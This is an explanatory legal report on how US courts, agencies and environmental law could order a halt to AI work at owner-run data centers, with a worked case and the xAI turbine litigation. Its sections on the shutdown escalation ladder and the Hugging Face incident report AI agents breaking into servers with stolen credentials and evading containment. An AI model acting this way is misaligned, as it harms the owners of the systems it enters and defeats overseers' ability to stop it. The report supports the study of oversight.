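# Emergency legal powers to halt AI work at privately owned data centers

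## What does halting AI work at an owner-run data center involve?

Developers train and run large AI models on thousands of specialized chips in data centers, the biggest of which draw hundreds of megawatts (MW) of electricity. Stopping this work in an emergency is a legal problem as well as an engineering one, because somebody must have the authority to order a company to stop, though much of the public discussion focuses on engineering an AI "kill switch". A halt order is any binding government or court command to stop training a model, stop serving it to users or shut down the facility. In the United States, the possible grounds for one include lawsuits, environmental enforcement, control over electricity, export controls, emergency declarations, seizure and a few laws written for AI. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the president prioritize defense orders and allocate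 materials, services and facilities, is another possible ground.

### Owned clusters and private cutoffs

Many developers rent computing from a cloud provider, which owns the building and the chips and gives them access through an account. If the provider closes the account, the developer's work on those machines ends. A supplier's refusal to keep providing computing is called a private cutoff. It requires no statute or court order, so an official worried about a training run on rented machines can start by calling the provider.

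An owned cluster is a large set of AI chips run by the company that owns them, on a site it controls. No outside computing provider can stop the work by closing the company's account. The owner still depends on other suppliers, including a utility, a gas supplier and internet carriers, but none of them provides the computing. Colossus, the Memphis data center where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its Grok models, is a site of roughly this kind. A magazine report in the AI Incident Database describes a hangar bigger than a dozen football fields. A developer can also own one site and rent others, in which case a provider could cut off only the rented sites.

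### Four things an order can aim at

An order to halt AI work has to name what must stop, because "stop the AI" is too vague for a judge or a regulator to enforce. The order could target at least four things: a training run, a deployed model, the facility, or the facility's electricity.

A training run is a single computing job that adjusts the numbers, called weights, that make up a model. It uses many chips for weeks or months, and the software saves copies of the weights during the run. An order that ends the run leaves those copies on disk, the chips in their racks and any earlier models in service. If the order lapsed, the owner could resume training from the last saved copy.

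A deployed model is one that already answers users' requests, which engineers call serving. Withdrawing a deployed model does not affect a nearby training run, or vice versa. Serving takes far less computing than training. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that a model can therefore run at many small, inconspicuous sites that could not have trained it. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) adds that companies spread AI systems over several data centers with their own backup systems, so closing one site may leave the service running from another.

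Closing the facility is a blunter measure because it stops everything the machines there are doing, including AI training and serving. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that shutting down a single building or data center "could be trivially easy" and would involve cutting the power or the internet connection. He was describing the physical act, not whether anyone may lawfully enter and carry it out.

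Cutting grid power is in some ways the least reliable way to halt work at a data center, though it looks like the simplest, since the site may have other sources of electricity. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators during a heat wave, to free grid power for household air conditioning (Hale, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026). The department was not trying to stop any computing, which the generators exist to keep running. A sudden drop in demand also affects other people on the grid. In July 2024 a voltage fluctuation made 60 data centers in northern Virginia disconnect at once, which left a surplus of 1,500 MW and required emergency adjustments, according to the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard.

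Planners for AI emergencies make similar distinctions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centers, networks and power supply as separate targets, alongside factories and robots, and grades possible responses in three classes of severity. Targeted isolation of a system is in the lowest class, denial of computing infrastructure is in the middle one, and shutting down power is in the highest, where the planner accepts catastrophic collateral damage. Gruetzemacher has much larger shutdowns in mind than disconnecting one customer, but the ordering still suggests why an official would want a halt order to be as narrow as the danger allows.

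### The escalation ladder

Colgan, a political scientist who directs the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, published the white paper with three contributors in October 2026. They arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system as a ladder of six rungs, from watching it to disconnecting its data center from the grid. For each rung, the table lists who they expect to act and who would have to act if the system ran on an owned cluster. The last column is an inference from the definition of an owned cluster.

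| Rung | Action | Who acts, in the white paper | Who acts at an owned cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The owner |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The owner |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | The owner |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The owner |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator (a landlord for other firms' machines) | Internet carriers and exchanges |
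| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | The same, for the grid's share of the power only |

On an owned cluster, one company controls all of the first four rungs, whereas on rented machines they involve several companies, one of which may cooperate when another will not. The owner may have good shutdown procedures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), for example, reports that OpenAI is working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". But an official cannot rely on a procedure that the owner controls if the owner disagrees that there is an emergency.

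Colgan and colleagues are pessimistic about compelling a halt. If the United States concluded tomorrow that it had to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its power, they write, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". They regard the courts as the realistic route when companies do not act voluntarily, and a grid cutoff as at best a weak backstop, partly because backup power can keep a site running. A court order could overcome an unwilling operator at rung 4, but it would take time. At rung 5 the government would have to reach many private parties, under legal authorities that they call "ill-suited, untested, or both". Officials might also fail to agree quickly enough that the situation justified compulsion.

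Not all of this applies to a defiant owner. Colgan and colleagues write about deployed models that have escaped the control of the company deploying them, not about training runs. Their example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a model from one company and runs it in a data center belonging to another. They exclude misuse by a human operator and ordinary system failure because both "have owners who can be ordered to act". An owner who fully controls a training run and refuses to stop it is much closer to those excluded cases. Court action looks more promising here than in the white paper's example because there is one company to sue, at a known address. However, a court would still need time to act, and the grid would still provide little leverage.

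The paper also excludes a civilizational emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. Governments do sometimes act this way, but that doesn't establish what an official may lawfully order in ordinary circumstances after a worrying test result.

### Why an official needs a legal source

An American official can give a private company orders only under a power granted by a constitution or a statute. Even organizations that run the power grid need such authority. PJM Interconnection, the biggest US grid operator, proposed a framework that would push data centers onto their own generators when supply ran dangerously low. In the same proposal, according to a Reuters report on Slashdot, PJM said that it did not currently have the authority to curtail power to those sites and would need the cooperation of others.

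The leading case on the president's power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1952. The United States was fighting in Korea, and the steel companies and their union could not agree on new contracts. After federal mediation and a referral to a wage board failed, the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons, so a few hours before the deadline he ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action.

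The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government argued that even a brief interruption of steel production would endanger the nation, and that the president therefore had "inherent power" to act. The Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote in the Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that the president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". Black found no statute that authorized the seizure. Two statutes allowed the president to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. The government dismissed the seizure procedure in the DPA as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress had also rejected an amendment in 1947 that would have allowed seizures in labor emergencies. Black found no authority for the seizure in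 the Constitution either. He held that a commander in chief cannot take private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production, and that the duty to execute the laws does not give the president power to make them.

The government's best argument was probably that presidents had seized plants before without clear statutory backing. Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress* counts eight such seizures in the First World War and eleven in the Second, based on a list in Justice Felix Frankfurter's concurring opinion. Black answered that even if earlier presidents had done this, Congress had not lost its exclusive authority to make the laws.

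Black's reasoning is stark, and lawyers now rely more on the concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, argued that a president's powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" according to what Congress has done. He distinguished three situations, in a grouping he himself called somewhat over-simplified:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His authority is then at its maximum, because it combines his own powers with all that Congress can delegate, and anyone who attacks the order carries a heavy burden of persuasion.
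2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own independent powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where authority may be shared or uncertain. The outcome is likely to depend on events more than on abstract theory.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

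Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had laid down three policies for taking industrial property, and Truman had followed none of them. Jackson also rejected the argument that an emergency justified the seizure. The founders knew what emergencies were, he wrote, and suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He wanted Congress to legislate in advance, as it had often done. In 1939 the attorney general had listed ninety-nine statutory powers that a president could use in war or a national emergency.

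Truman wanted to keep the mills running, while a halt order would stop work at a data center, but both actions need a legal source. A president with statutory authority to order an AI company to end a training run would be in the strongest position Jackson described. Without that authority, the company's lawyers would look for signs that Congress had chosen another method or refused the power. A bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut off AI systems had stalled by September 2026, according to The Indian Express. The lawyers would surely raise it, though a stalled bill is weaker evidence of Congress's will than the amendment Congress voted down in 1947.

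A halt order that eventually fails in court could still hold up a training run for some time if judges leave it in force meanwhile. In Sawyer's case, a district court forbade him to continue on April 30, three weeks after the seizure, by issuing a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending. An appeals court suspended the injunction the same day. The Supreme Court heard argument on May 12 and ruled on June 2, which was fast by its standards, but the companies had by then waited nearly eight weeks for a final ruling on an order that the president had no power to give.

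*Youngstown* concerns the federal executive. A governor or state regulator acts under state law instead, but must also be able to cite a specific provision.

### The worked case

These questions are easier to answer for a particular site. Suppose a company owns a 500 MW cluster in one US state. On-site turbines supply 300 MW, the public grid supplies the other 200 MW, and diesel generators provide backup. Some of the engineers are foreign nationals. Federal officials judge that a training run there is dangerous and ask the owner to stop it. The owner refuses.

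The power supply in the worked case is realistic. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* reports that xAI's Memphis site operates 35 turbines without pollution controls or adequate permits, and TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* puts Anthropic's investment in on-site gas turbines at $3.4 billion. On-site generation lets a developer open a site before the grid can serve it. It also means that, in the worked case, losing the grid connection would remove only two fifths of the normal supply, even with the diesel engines off.

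The turbines emit pollutants, so environmental regulators have a role. The grid connection involves a utility and the bodies that supervise it. The foreign engineers make export control relevant, because American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. The owner's refusal rules out the first four rungs of the ladder unless a court or an agency can compel the owner to carry them out.

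The same four questions apply to each power. Does a judge, an agency, a governor or the president give the order? Does the order stop the training run, a deployed model, the whole site or only its grid supply? How soon does the work stop, given that a run may finish within weeks or months and the owner will probably go to court? And what work continues, either on power from the site's own turbines or on machines elsewhere?

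## Can a court order the owner to stop?

A court can order an AI company to stop a training run, even if the company owns the chips. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, binds the company and its staff wherever their machines are. Getting one is hard because someone with a right to sue must find a law that the owner is breaking or is about to break, and persuade a judge to act before the trial, which could be a year or more away.

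### What a judge needs

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means it faces a concrete injury that the defendant is causing and that the court's order would relieve. A general fear of AI isn't enough. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who expected the government to intercept their calls lacked standing, because the interception was not "certainly impending". The federal government can establish standing more easily because it can sue to enforce its own laws. State courts set their own rules, and some allow more plaintiffs to sue.

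The plaintiff also needs a legal claim, because danger alone does not make an activity unlawful. With a claim in hand, it can ask for a preliminary injunction. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2008, it then has to show four things:

1. It will probably win the case in the end.
2. Without the order, it will probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot later repair.
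3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favors the order.
4. The order is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups said that Navy sonar injured whales and dolphins. The Navy answered that it had trained with sonar off southern California for 40 years without one documented injury to a marine mammal. The appeals court had upheld restrictions on the sonar under a rule that a possibility of irreparable harm could be enough. Akin Gump's *United States Supreme Court Tightens Standard for Preliminary and Permanent Injunctions* (2008) explains that the Supreme Court rejected that rule and required plaintiffs to show that such harm is probable. The Court added that even a probable injury to the animals would not have outweighed the public's interest in realistic naval training.

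Judges' deference to the military on such questions would help federal officials who sued an AI company on national security grounds. But the government may also need the company. In a suit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, over xAI's turbines, the Justice Department has sided with xAI, pointing out that the military used Grok during its attack on Iran to help deploy more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*. An owner with defense contracts would likewise argue that the military's use of its AI serves the public interest.

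### Emergency orders and contempt

A temporary restraining order is a short emergency injunction. Under *Rule 65. Injunctions and Restraining Orders*, part of the rules for civil cases in federal courts, a judge can issue one without notice to the owner, though a preliminary injunction requires notice. The plaintiff must swear to specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the judge can hear the owner. The plaintiff's lawyer must also describe any efforts to give notice and explain why the judge should not require it. An order issued without notice lasts at most 14 days, but the judge can extend it for an equal period for good cause, or for longer if the owner consents.

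The order has to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. "Stop all dangerous AI work" would be too vague, but an order to suspend a named training job and not restart it on any other machine would probably be specific enough. It would bind the company, its officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else who knows about the order and actively helps the company evade it, so the owner couldn't finish the run by sending the weights to a friendly cloud provider. It is less clear whether the order would bind a utility that merely keeps selling electricity, so a careful plaintiff would name the utility as a defendant too. The United States is exempt from posting security, but private plaintiffs normally have to post enough to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, which could be a prohibitive sum for a large cluster.

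Courts enforce these orders through contempt. In civil contempt, a judge imposes daily fines or jails executives until the company complies, while criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. In 1946, the United Mine Workers ignored a federal judge's temporary restraining order against a coal strike, and the judge fined the union $3.5 million. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court cut the fine to $700,000, with the rest due if the union still did not comply. It also held that the union had to obey the order until a court set it aside, even if the order later proved to be wrong. Under this rule, an AI company ordered to stop training would have to stop while it challenged the order.

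Fines may not deter a company that expects its next model to earn billions of dollars. The Supreme Court also made very large fines slower to impose in 1994, when it required a jury trial before a court could punish widespread violations of a complex injunction with $52 million in fines. The threat of jail is more persuasive. Federal rules also let a court appoint someone else to carry out a specific act at a disobedient party's expense. The court could use this power to send engineers to stop the AI work, though it would probably need to have issued a preliminary injunction rather than a temporary restraining order.

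### After a break-in

The clearest federal claim is against an owner whose AI system breaks into someone else's network. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, is mostly a criminal statute, but anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue for money and an injunction. They must usually show at least $5,000 of loss in a year, including the cost of investigating and repairing the damage.

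Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, would have easily met that threshold in July 2026. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* summarizes a court motion in which the attorney general described the attack on the company. According to the motion, OpenAI had been training agents to keep trying even when they had no legitimate way to finish a task. It launched a new fleet on July 8, and more than 500 agents worked together to enter Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials. Hugging Face's staff watched the attack but could not stop it, even by destroying their own server clusters. It ended on July 12. These are one side's allegations, though OpenAI has acknowledged the incident and called it serious.

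Intent is the main obstacle to a federal claim. The statute covers someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorization, and OpenAI can reply that nobody at the company meant to hack anyone. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, notes that a human who did the same thing would have committed a felony, but the agents are not defendants. California partly addresses this problem through its civil code, which bars a defendant from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is relying on that provision against OpenAI. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly" under the state's own anti-hacking law. Knowledge would be easier to prove after a second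 incident, because a company that repeated a training method after seeing it produce break-ins could hardly claim that it didn't expect more.

The victim may also decline to sue. LASST sued OpenAI after Hugging Face indicated that it would not go to court and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). As far as it knows, LASST has not suffered such a hack. A federal court would probably dismiss its suit for lack of standing, so LASST sued in state court under California's unfair competition law. That law requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property, but in 2023 the state's supreme court let a doctors' association meet the requirement by showing that it had diverted staff time to fight the practice it was suing over. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without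 merit".

Federal officials might not need a private victim. The anti-hacking statute's definition of a person who can sue includes government entities, and the Florida motion lists the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission among the targets of attempted intrusions by OpenAI's agents. An agency that spent enough responding to such an attempt could plausibly bring its own suit.

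Even a successful suit might not stop training. LASST wants an order to keep OpenAI's technology out of other people's computers, which OpenAI could obey by building better containment. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to give plaintiffs no broader relief than they need, so an order for one victim might protect only that victim's systems. To get training halted, a plaintiff would have to show that the training run itself was causing the break-ins. If Florida's account is right, agents can attack outsiders during training, before the company has a finished model to release, so pausing training until the company fixed its containment would fit the violation.

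One precedent for stopping software is a 2011 emergency order in which a federal judge in Connecticut let the Justice Department take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and send the malicious program a command to stop. But the department could rely on statutes against fraud and wiretapping, and the defendants were anonymous criminals who did not come to court to object.

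### Public nuisance and consumer protection

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. State attorneys general have used the claim against polluters, opioid companies and tobacco companies. It does not depend on a contract or a single victim, so it might suit a danger from a data center that threatens people both nearby and far away.

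Florida included public nuisance among the ten counts of its suit against OpenAI, which it filed on June 1, 2026. On September 28 it asked the judge to bar OpenAI, until the case ends, from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. For this request, the attorney general relied on a consumer protection statute that expressly authorizes injunctions. He argues that under Florida law the state therefore only has to show that it will probably win, and doesn't have to prove irreparable harm, the hardest part of the *Winter* test. The argument would be weaker in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) that the usual test applies even to a federal agency unless Congress has clearly replaced it.

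Other plaintiffs have followed. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, partly to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. On November 12 a coalition of nonprofits sued five developers in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the coalition wants to bar them from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models. Florida's motion was still pending at that point.

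The breadth of these requests is a weakness. A judge would have to define "more capable" or "aligned with human values" precisely enough to jail someone for violating the order. Nuisance claims also face resistance. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it would not extend public nuisance law to making and selling lawful products. Consumer law is an awkward fit for training too, since a company can train a model without selling it. In the worked case, the attorney general of the state where the cluster sits would do better to ask for a narrow order against one training run, based on evidence about that run.

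### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can ask a federal court for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is violating the law or is about to. Congress wrote a test for these cases that weighs the equities against the commission's chance of success, and the wording of that test favors the plaintiff more than *Winter* does.

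The FTC can treat a practice as unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid. A deployed model that harms its users could meet that definition, but an unreleased model in training has no users. If the FTC sued the owner over deceptive safety promises, the order would normally address the promises rather than the training. Some FTC settlements have covered models themselves. In 2021, for example, the photo company Everalbum agreed to delete algorithms built from customers' photos. The violation in that case was the company's misuse of the photos. To halt a dangerous training run, the commission would need to show an equally direct link between the run and harm to consumers.

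### Suing without a statute

The Justice Department could try asking a judge to stop the run solely on the ground that it threatens the nation. It did something like this in 1894, when a boycott led by Eugene Debs's American Railway Union stopped trains across much of the country. A federal court in Chicago ordered the union's leaders to end the obstruction, and Debs went to jail for contempt when they carried on. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his sentence without relying on any particular statute. It reasoned that the federal government was responsible for interstate commerce and the mail, and could ask its own courts to remove an obstruction to either.

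*Debs* is still good law, but the government has had mixed results relying on it. In the 1970s two federal appeals courts refused to let the Justice Department sue to protect residents of state institutions without a statute authorizing the suit. In 2021 the department relied on *Debs* to challenge a Texas abortion law and won an injunction, which an appeals court suspended two days later. Applying *Debs* to a training run that had obstructed nothing would extend it further. If agents from the cluster were disrupting payment networks or railways, the situation would resemble *Debs* much more closely.

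By contrast, the government lost *New York Times v. United States* (1971). It had asked the courts to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. No statute authorized the request, and the Supreme Court refused it by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. Justice Thurgood Marshall stressed that Congress had considered and declined to give the executive this kind of power. The AI company's lawyers would quote both opinions. The government would answer that the case was about newspapers and that a cluster is more like a blocked railway, which is partly an argument about free speech.

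### A run that has harmed no one yet

A court can order an owner to stop before any harm occurs. In 1981, the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order that made a company close a chemical waste landfill and dig up what it had buried, although the site had not yet hurt anybody. Experts had testified that the ground might sink into an old coal mine beneath the site and that the chemicals could react and explode. The court found the harm probable enough to justify the order. One justice added that courts should be able to act on a lower probability when the potential harm is devastating.

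AI plaintiffs need that last argument, but *Winter* makes it difficult in federal court. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, an article on the nonprofits' suit, cites a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI development has a 25 percent chance of leading to disastrous outcomes. Florida quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, on "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control. Amodei's figure has no timeframe, so it doesn't show how likely harm is before trial, and it doesn't concern any particular run. A plaintiff would do better to prove a smaller harm that is likely to happen soon, such as another break-in next week.

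Strong evidence would therefore concern the specific run, such as test results from its latest saved copy, logs of agents escaping their environment, and a sworn explanation of why the company's containment would fail before the next hearing. The plaintiff would also have to show that stopping the run would prevent the harm. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to bar Anthropic from training on music publishers' song lyrics because the publishers' request was too broad and they had not shown irreparable harm, according to Sustainable Tech Partner. That was a copyright dispute, but a safety plaintiff could fail for the same reasons.

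Judges have been willing to freeze construction. *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* (Batt, 2026) reports that a Minnesota court stopped work on a data center development of more than 100 acres in May 2026. In August, a Massachusetts judge blocked four new diesel generators at a data center in Lowell. Operations already under way are harder to stop. But the owner keeps the saved copies of the model, so a pause in training causes delay and expense without destroying the work. That helps the plaintiff on the balance of hardships.

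The case of Reserve Mining, an iron ore company, suggests how an appeals court might treat an uncertain danger. In April 1974 a federal judge closed the company's Minnesota plant because it was releasing asbestos-like fibers into the air and Lake Superior. An appeals court let the plant reopen after about two days. A year later the same court agreed that the fibers were a reasonable cause for medical concern, but it gave the company time to fix the problem because nobody had shown that illness was probable.

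### The owner's free-speech defense

The owner would probably also argue that the First Amendment protects the training run. Federal appeals courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Under the owner's argument, a model is an expressive work, training is how the company writes it, and an order to stop is a prior restraint, the kind of advance censorship that the newspapers defeated in 1971.

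The reply to a First Amendment objection is that code also does things, and the government can regulate what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs. *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) may help the government even more. New York authorities wanted to close an adult bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court found no First Amendment obstacle, since the state was not closing the store over its books.

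An order against a training run that produces break-ins resembles *Arcara*. The owner's free-speech defense is stronger when the order withdraws a deployed model, because people are using it to write and to find information. It is strongest when officials object to what the model tells people. The law on whether AI output counts as speech is unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if output is speech, a court may be able to block it temporarily. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and the order held for about six months, until others published similar material. In that case, a statute on nuclear secrets expressly allowed the government to seek an injunction.

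### The worked case in court

Suppose first that agents from the 500 MW cluster have broken into a federal agency's network, and the Justice Department sues under the anti-hacking statute. The table below shows a realistic timetable. The first two rows are estimates, and Rule 65 sets the 14-day and 28-day limits.

| Day | What happens | The training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The department files its complaint, sworn evidence and a request for a temporary restraining order | Continues |
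| 1 to 3 | The judge hears both sides briefly and grants the order | Stops, if the owner obeys |
| 14 | The order expires unless the judge extends it | Stays paused if extended |
| By 28 | The judge rules on a preliminary injunction | Stays paused if granted |
| Days after that | The owner asks an appeals court to suspend the injunction | Resumes if the court agrees |
| Months later | The appeals court rules on the injunction itself | Depends on the ruling |

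The owner generally cannot appeal a temporary restraining order, so its first good chance of relief comes at the preliminary injunction stage. Appeals courts can then move quickly, as they did for Reserve Mining and Texas. The Pentagon Papers case went from the first restraining order to a final Supreme Court decision in 15 days.

A state attorney general could take much longer, because the owner can try to move the suit to federal court, and a training run could finish in the meantime. OpenAI moved Florida's suit this way, and the case was before a federal judge by July 13 (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). On September 10, Mealey's reported that the case had been sent back to state court (2026, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*). Florida asked for a temporary injunction only after that, so OpenAI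 did not cause all of the delay.

Suppose there has been no break-in and officials have only a worrying test result. The anti-hacking claim would no longer apply, the FTC would have no injured consumers to point to, and the Justice Department could rely only on *Debs*. A judge might order a pause of a few days if the evidence was frightening enough, but the department would probably struggle to keep the pause in place.

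An order that survived a legal challenge would cover the company's other machines as well as the cluster if the judge worded it that way. The company could still serve its existing models and keep the saved weights unless the order also prohibited this.

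## Can environmental law shut down on-site turbines?

An owner that makes its own electricity usually has to burn fuel, and American law, mainly the Clean Air Act, requires permits to build and run a large source of air pollution. If the owner lacks them, a regulator or a neighbor can ask a judge to order the generators shut off, and doesn't have to prove anything about AI. The NAACP has sued under the Act over the gas turbines that power one of xAI's data centers, and its suit has survived two motions to dismiss. But the turbines were still running in late October 2026, six months after the NAACP sued.

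### Permits and who enforces them

The Clean Air Act's permits apply to stationary sources, such as power plants and factories, while separate rules cover cars, trucks and other mobile sources. "Major" sources need the strictest construction permit. Where the air meets federal standards, a turbine plant is major if it could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, such as the nitrogen oxides that form smog. Its owner must show through modeling that the plant will not raise pollution above federal limits, and must install the best available pollution controls. States issue most of these permits under plans approved by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which can enforce both those plans and its own rules.

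Section 113 of the Act contains the EPA's ordinary enforcement powers. The agency can order the owner to comply, impose a penalty itself, or sue for an injunction and larger penalties. If the owner has violated a state plan or a permit, the EPA must notify the owner and wait 30 days before acting, and a compliance order can give the owner up to a year to comply. Another provision lets the agency act directly to prevent construction of a major source that breaks the permit rules. The maximum civil penalty is $124,426 per day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of a large cluster, so an injunction would worry the owner much more.

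Private parties can also enforce the Act by suing in federal court under section 304 for an injunction and for penalties payable to the US Treasury. They normally have to give the EPA, the state and the owner 60 days' notice, but they can sue immediately over a major source being built without a permit. The private suit cannot go ahead if the EPA or the state is already "diligently prosecuting" its own case over the same violation of an emission standard.

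Standing is easier to establish here than in a suit over the dangers of AI, because the neighbors breathe the exhaust. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) describes a nurse who lives less than a mile from xAI's turbines and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. Noise can also support a nuisance claim under state law, though a judge could order sound barriers or quiet hours and leave the plant open.

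### Turbines on trailers

The turbines in the NAACP's case are in Southaven, Mississippi, and power Colossus 2, an xAI data center just across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would not need permits. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the regulator called them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech started installing them in August.

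The EPA took a different view in January 2026, when it issued new emission standards for gas turbines. The rule has a category for temporary turbines, but the EPA declined to treat portable ones as "nonroad engines", a class of movable machinery that can escape the permits for stationary sources. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* describes this as a ruling that such turbines need permits before they can run. Earthjustice, one of the NAACP's law firms, slightly oversimplifies, because whether a plant needs a particular permit also depends on its emissions and the state's plan. The rule still weakened xAI's argument. The EPA's older turbine standards had already defined a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even when it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability".

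### What the NAACP alleges

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sent xAI a notice on February 13, 2026, and sued in federal court 60 days later, on April 14. They alleged that the company had at least 27 turbines in Southaven totaling at least 495 MW, nearly the full demand of the worked case. They also alleged that the plant could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the major-source threshold, and about 19 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen with a 10-ton threshold. According to the NAACP, only the 14 smallest turbines had catalytic equipment for removing nitrogen oxides. It took the concrete pads beneath the turbines as a sign that xAI expected to generate power there for years.

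The plaintiffs asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI obtained permits and to require better pollution controls. On May 6, they also asked for a preliminary injunction. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* said that xAI had responded to the February notice by bringing in six more turbines.

Published turbine counts differ so much because the plant kept growing. *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit* (2026) covers the court filings from June, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) gives a count for July, and Lin's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) gives one for October.

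| Date | Turbines in Southaven | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | Aerial photographs in the complaint |
| April 7, 2026 | At least 27 | Satellite images in the complaint |
| May 6, 2026 | 33 | The NAACP's lawyers |
| Mid-May 2026 | 57 | An NAACP court filing of June 12 |
| July 2026 | 59 | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | 69 | Lin |

The alleged emissions also rose. By October 20, the plaintiffs' lawyers said in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. No court has confirmed these figures. If the turbine counts are right, xAI more than doubled its turbines while the case was pending, so the suit alone did little to deter it.

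### The Justice Department steps in

On June 15, the Justice Department asked to join the suit as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), it noted that the Act lets the United States intervene in a citizen suit at any time. It argued that an intervening plaintiff has the same rights as an original one, including the right to drop a case before the defendant answers the complaint. It also argued that letting the NAACP continue over the government's objection would allow private citizens to exercise a power to enforce federal law that the Constitution gives to the president.

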